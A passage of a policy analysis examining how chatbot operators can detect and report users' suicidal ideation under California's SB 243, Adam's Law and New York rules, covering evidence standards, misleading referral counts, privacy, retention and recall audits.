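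A provider can comply with a ban on harmful content by using a classifier that checks the chatbot's replies, as Mila's guardrail does. The draft's three levels also require a detector for users' messages.

### What "evidence-based" can mean

SB 243 requires "evidence-based" methods for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't define the term. The requirement appears in the section on yearly reports, but those reports don't have to include any such measurement. So an operator could read it as a standard for its live detector or for statistics that it never has to publish.

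Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate method for predicting whether someone intends to harm themselves outside strict clinical settings. Methods that analyse language depend on what people choose to disclose. According to Hanson, language models handle explicit statements well but passive or ambiguous ones inconsistently. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death lately as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. An operator that wants to comply therefore can't tell which method a regulator or court would accept.

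The weak results of the 53 studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled confirm Hanson's point about prediction. But SB 243 requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, not to predict suicide, and detectors can recognise many expressions of such thoughts. A method can also be "evidence-based" without being faultless, as in medicine, where doctors routinely use imperfect tests because they know roughly how often those tests are wrong. On this reading, an operator would comply if it wrote down what it counts as ideation, had clinicians label a random sample of its own conversations, and measured recall and false positives on that sample. It would repeat the test whenever it changed the detector.

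The law doesn't require evidence from conversations like the ones a detector scans. An operator could present a high score on Reddit posts as evidence, even for a detector like Zhang and Ren's, which did far worse on chatbot logs. An operator could also cite the evidence for the Columbia scale, although it comes from people answering the scale's questions, not from software inferring the answers from a chat. To exclude such cases, regulators would have to specify that the evidence must come from similar conversations.

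Under Connecticut's "clinical best practices" standard, two operators could follow different experts and both claim to comply, because clinicians disagree about passive ideation and about when a message calls for crisis resources.

### What a count of referrals reveals

From July 2027, each operator in California must report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, and the Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. Suppose three operators each scan one million messages, 500 of which contain a real signal, and show one referral per flag:

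| Operator | Recall | False positive rate | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3.1% | 450 | 30,985 | 31,435 |
| B | 90% | 0.045% | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| C | 40% | 0.07% | 200 | 700 | 900 |

A reports 35 times as many referrals as B but detects the same number of real signals. B and C report the same number of referrals, although C misses 300 signals and B misses only 50.

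The number of notifications also depends on the design of the app. Each banner counts separately, even if the same person receives 50 of them, so the two-hour gap between banners on Claude.ai lowers the count. The count may rise if an operator includes helplines that the chatbot mentions in its replies, but the law doesn't specify whether those are "notifications". In the Ash audit, 77 users with confirmed signals that the classifier had missed were referred to help in the chatbot's replies.

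An operator reporting under SB 243 can count its own referrals exactly, even if its detector is poor. Hanson expects missed passive ideation to make these reports inaccurate, but the error arises when a reader treats the referral count as the number of suicidal users.

The count can still show that a detector barely works. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have explicitly suicidal conversations in a given week. At that rate, a companion app with 10 million weekly users would have about 15,000 such users a week. If it reported 12 referrals for a whole year, something would almost certainly be wrong. A sudden drop from one year to the next would also need explaining, since the cause could be a broken detector, fewer false alarms or fewer users.

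To judge more than that, a reader would need the number of conversations scanned, and the recall and precision on a random sample. SB 243 limits the report to the items it lists, and these figures are not among them. An operator might be able to include test results in the description of its protocols, and it can publish them elsewhere.

### Scanning, inferring and keeping

A detector has to process every message, and at OpenAI's estimated base rate only one in 2,000 contains a signal. With companions, the other 1,999 may be about sex, debts or an unhappy marriage. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the operator already receives all of this text. Detection adds a judgement about the user's mental health, and often a record of that judgement.

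Hanson notes that such judgements count as protected health data under newer state laws, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which heavily restrict what companies can do with inferred health information. Of operator A's flags, 98.6% are false alarms. If A stored every flag as a sign of suicide risk, it would hold false health information about many people who had written about novels or bad days at work.

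Operators also have reasons to keep the conversations. They need examples to retrain the detector and to show an auditor what it did, and if a family sues, the log may be the only proof that the app gave a referral. Adam's Law requires an operator to keep the relevant chats for at least three years after it notifies a parent of an imminent threat, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The operator can't delete the child's account during that time.

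New York may instead limit which records operators can keep. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's second law, she announced that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health. Her speech may not describe the statute precisely, and the statute may have exceptions for emergencies. But an operator with teenage users in both states will have to work out which of their records it must keep and which it must erase.

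Removing names doesn't make chats safe to keep for training. Under US health privacy rules, one way to anonymise a record is to strip out 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and dates. Hanson points out that this often removes the context a model needs to learn from. For example, the message "Saturday, probably. My sister's away then" loses most of its meaning without the day and the sister. If the developer keeps such details, someone may be able to recognise the writer. Asking for consent is fairer, and China's draft would have required separate consent before providers trained models on users' chats. But people in crisis may refuse consent or later withdraw it, so the training data would lack the users it is most important to detect.

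The laws for minors further reduce privacy, including for adults. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine every user's age or treat all users as children. For people who use a chatbot through a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect the accepted methods to include facial analysis and government identification. An adult may be reluctant to talk about suicide with a chatbot that has just scanned their passport. New York reduces this problem by requiring operators to offer an option without government identification and to delete age data after the check.

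### When users disclose less

If people know that an app scans for suicidal thoughts and may tell someone, some of them will keep quiet. Suppose an operator improves its detector's recall from 80% to 90% and, at the same time, starts alerting parents. Of every 1,000 teenagers who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts, the old detector would have caught 800. If 112 of them now say nothing, the new detector catches 90% of the remaining 888, or about 799. The improvement is therefore lost if about one in nine of these teenagers stops disclosing.

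If alerts led some users to stop disclosing suicidal thoughts, the usual measures would not show it. A classifier with 90% recall would still score 90%, because testers can only count signals that people wrote down. An operator could roughly estimate the effect by introducing alerts in stages and comparing disclosure rates with and without them, though it would have to scan both groups' conversations.

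Keeping the alerts secret would be dishonest, and it would only delay the silence, because the first alert would reveal them. Adam's Law requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified, and to tell them when one is. It also forbids a notice that might put the child in serious danger, for example from a violent father. To apply that exception, someone has to look for signs of violence at home, usually in the same chats. A direct line to a crisis service avoids these problems and is probably the better choice for a teenager who is afraid of their parents.

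### Scanning on the device and keeping less

Running the detector on the user's phone can limit the loss of privacy. A 67-million-parameter encoder takes up about 67 megabytes at one byte per parameter, which is small enough for most phones. The app could show a helpline banner without telling the operator, and send only a running total for the yearly report.

If the chatbot runs on a server, the operator receives the conversation anyway, so on-device detection only prevents it from holding a separate list of people it considers suicidal. The operator also can't use the larger second model that removes most false alarms unless the phone uploads the flagged messages. Having a person review a flag or alerting a parent also requires the phone to upload something. On-device detection therefore suits banners, where false alarms do little harm, much better than alerts.

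Short retention, by contrast, can erase evidence of risk. An earlier version of Adam's Law, amended on 25 June 2026, would have required children's chats to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to longer storage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law only stops the chatbot from drawing on old chats by default. If the woman had written on Tuesday about not waking up and on Thursday about Saturday, 48-hour deletion could have erased the first message before she sent the second. The operator would also have had nothing to examine if she had later come to harm.

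Operators could keep a short note about a serious disclosure and delete the rest, much as ChatGPT does with its safety summaries. A note reveals far less about a user than a year of transcripts, but it is a more concentrated health record. Once the transcripts are deleted, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the note is accurate.

Measuring recall is the hardest task to reconcile with privacy, because someone has to look for signals in conversations that the detector did not flag. If 1% of conversations contain a signal, as in the Ash sample, an auditor needs to search about 10,000 conversations to find 100 signals. About 9,900 of those conversations would contain no signal, and the people who wrote them would gain nothing directly from the search. Even with 100 signals, a measured recall of 90% would mean a true recall between about 83% and 94%.

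A language model can do most of the searching, as it did for Ash, so that people read only the conversations it picks out. The audit would then miss whatever the model misses, unless people also read a small random sample. The Ash team used only conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. Other operators could reasonably follow this approach by asking for consent separately from the terms of service, storing the sample away from the live product, and deleting it after the audit. Users who agree may write differently from those who refuse, which would bias the result somewhat, but that is a smaller problem than not measuring recall, and the operator doesn't have to keep everyone else's chats.
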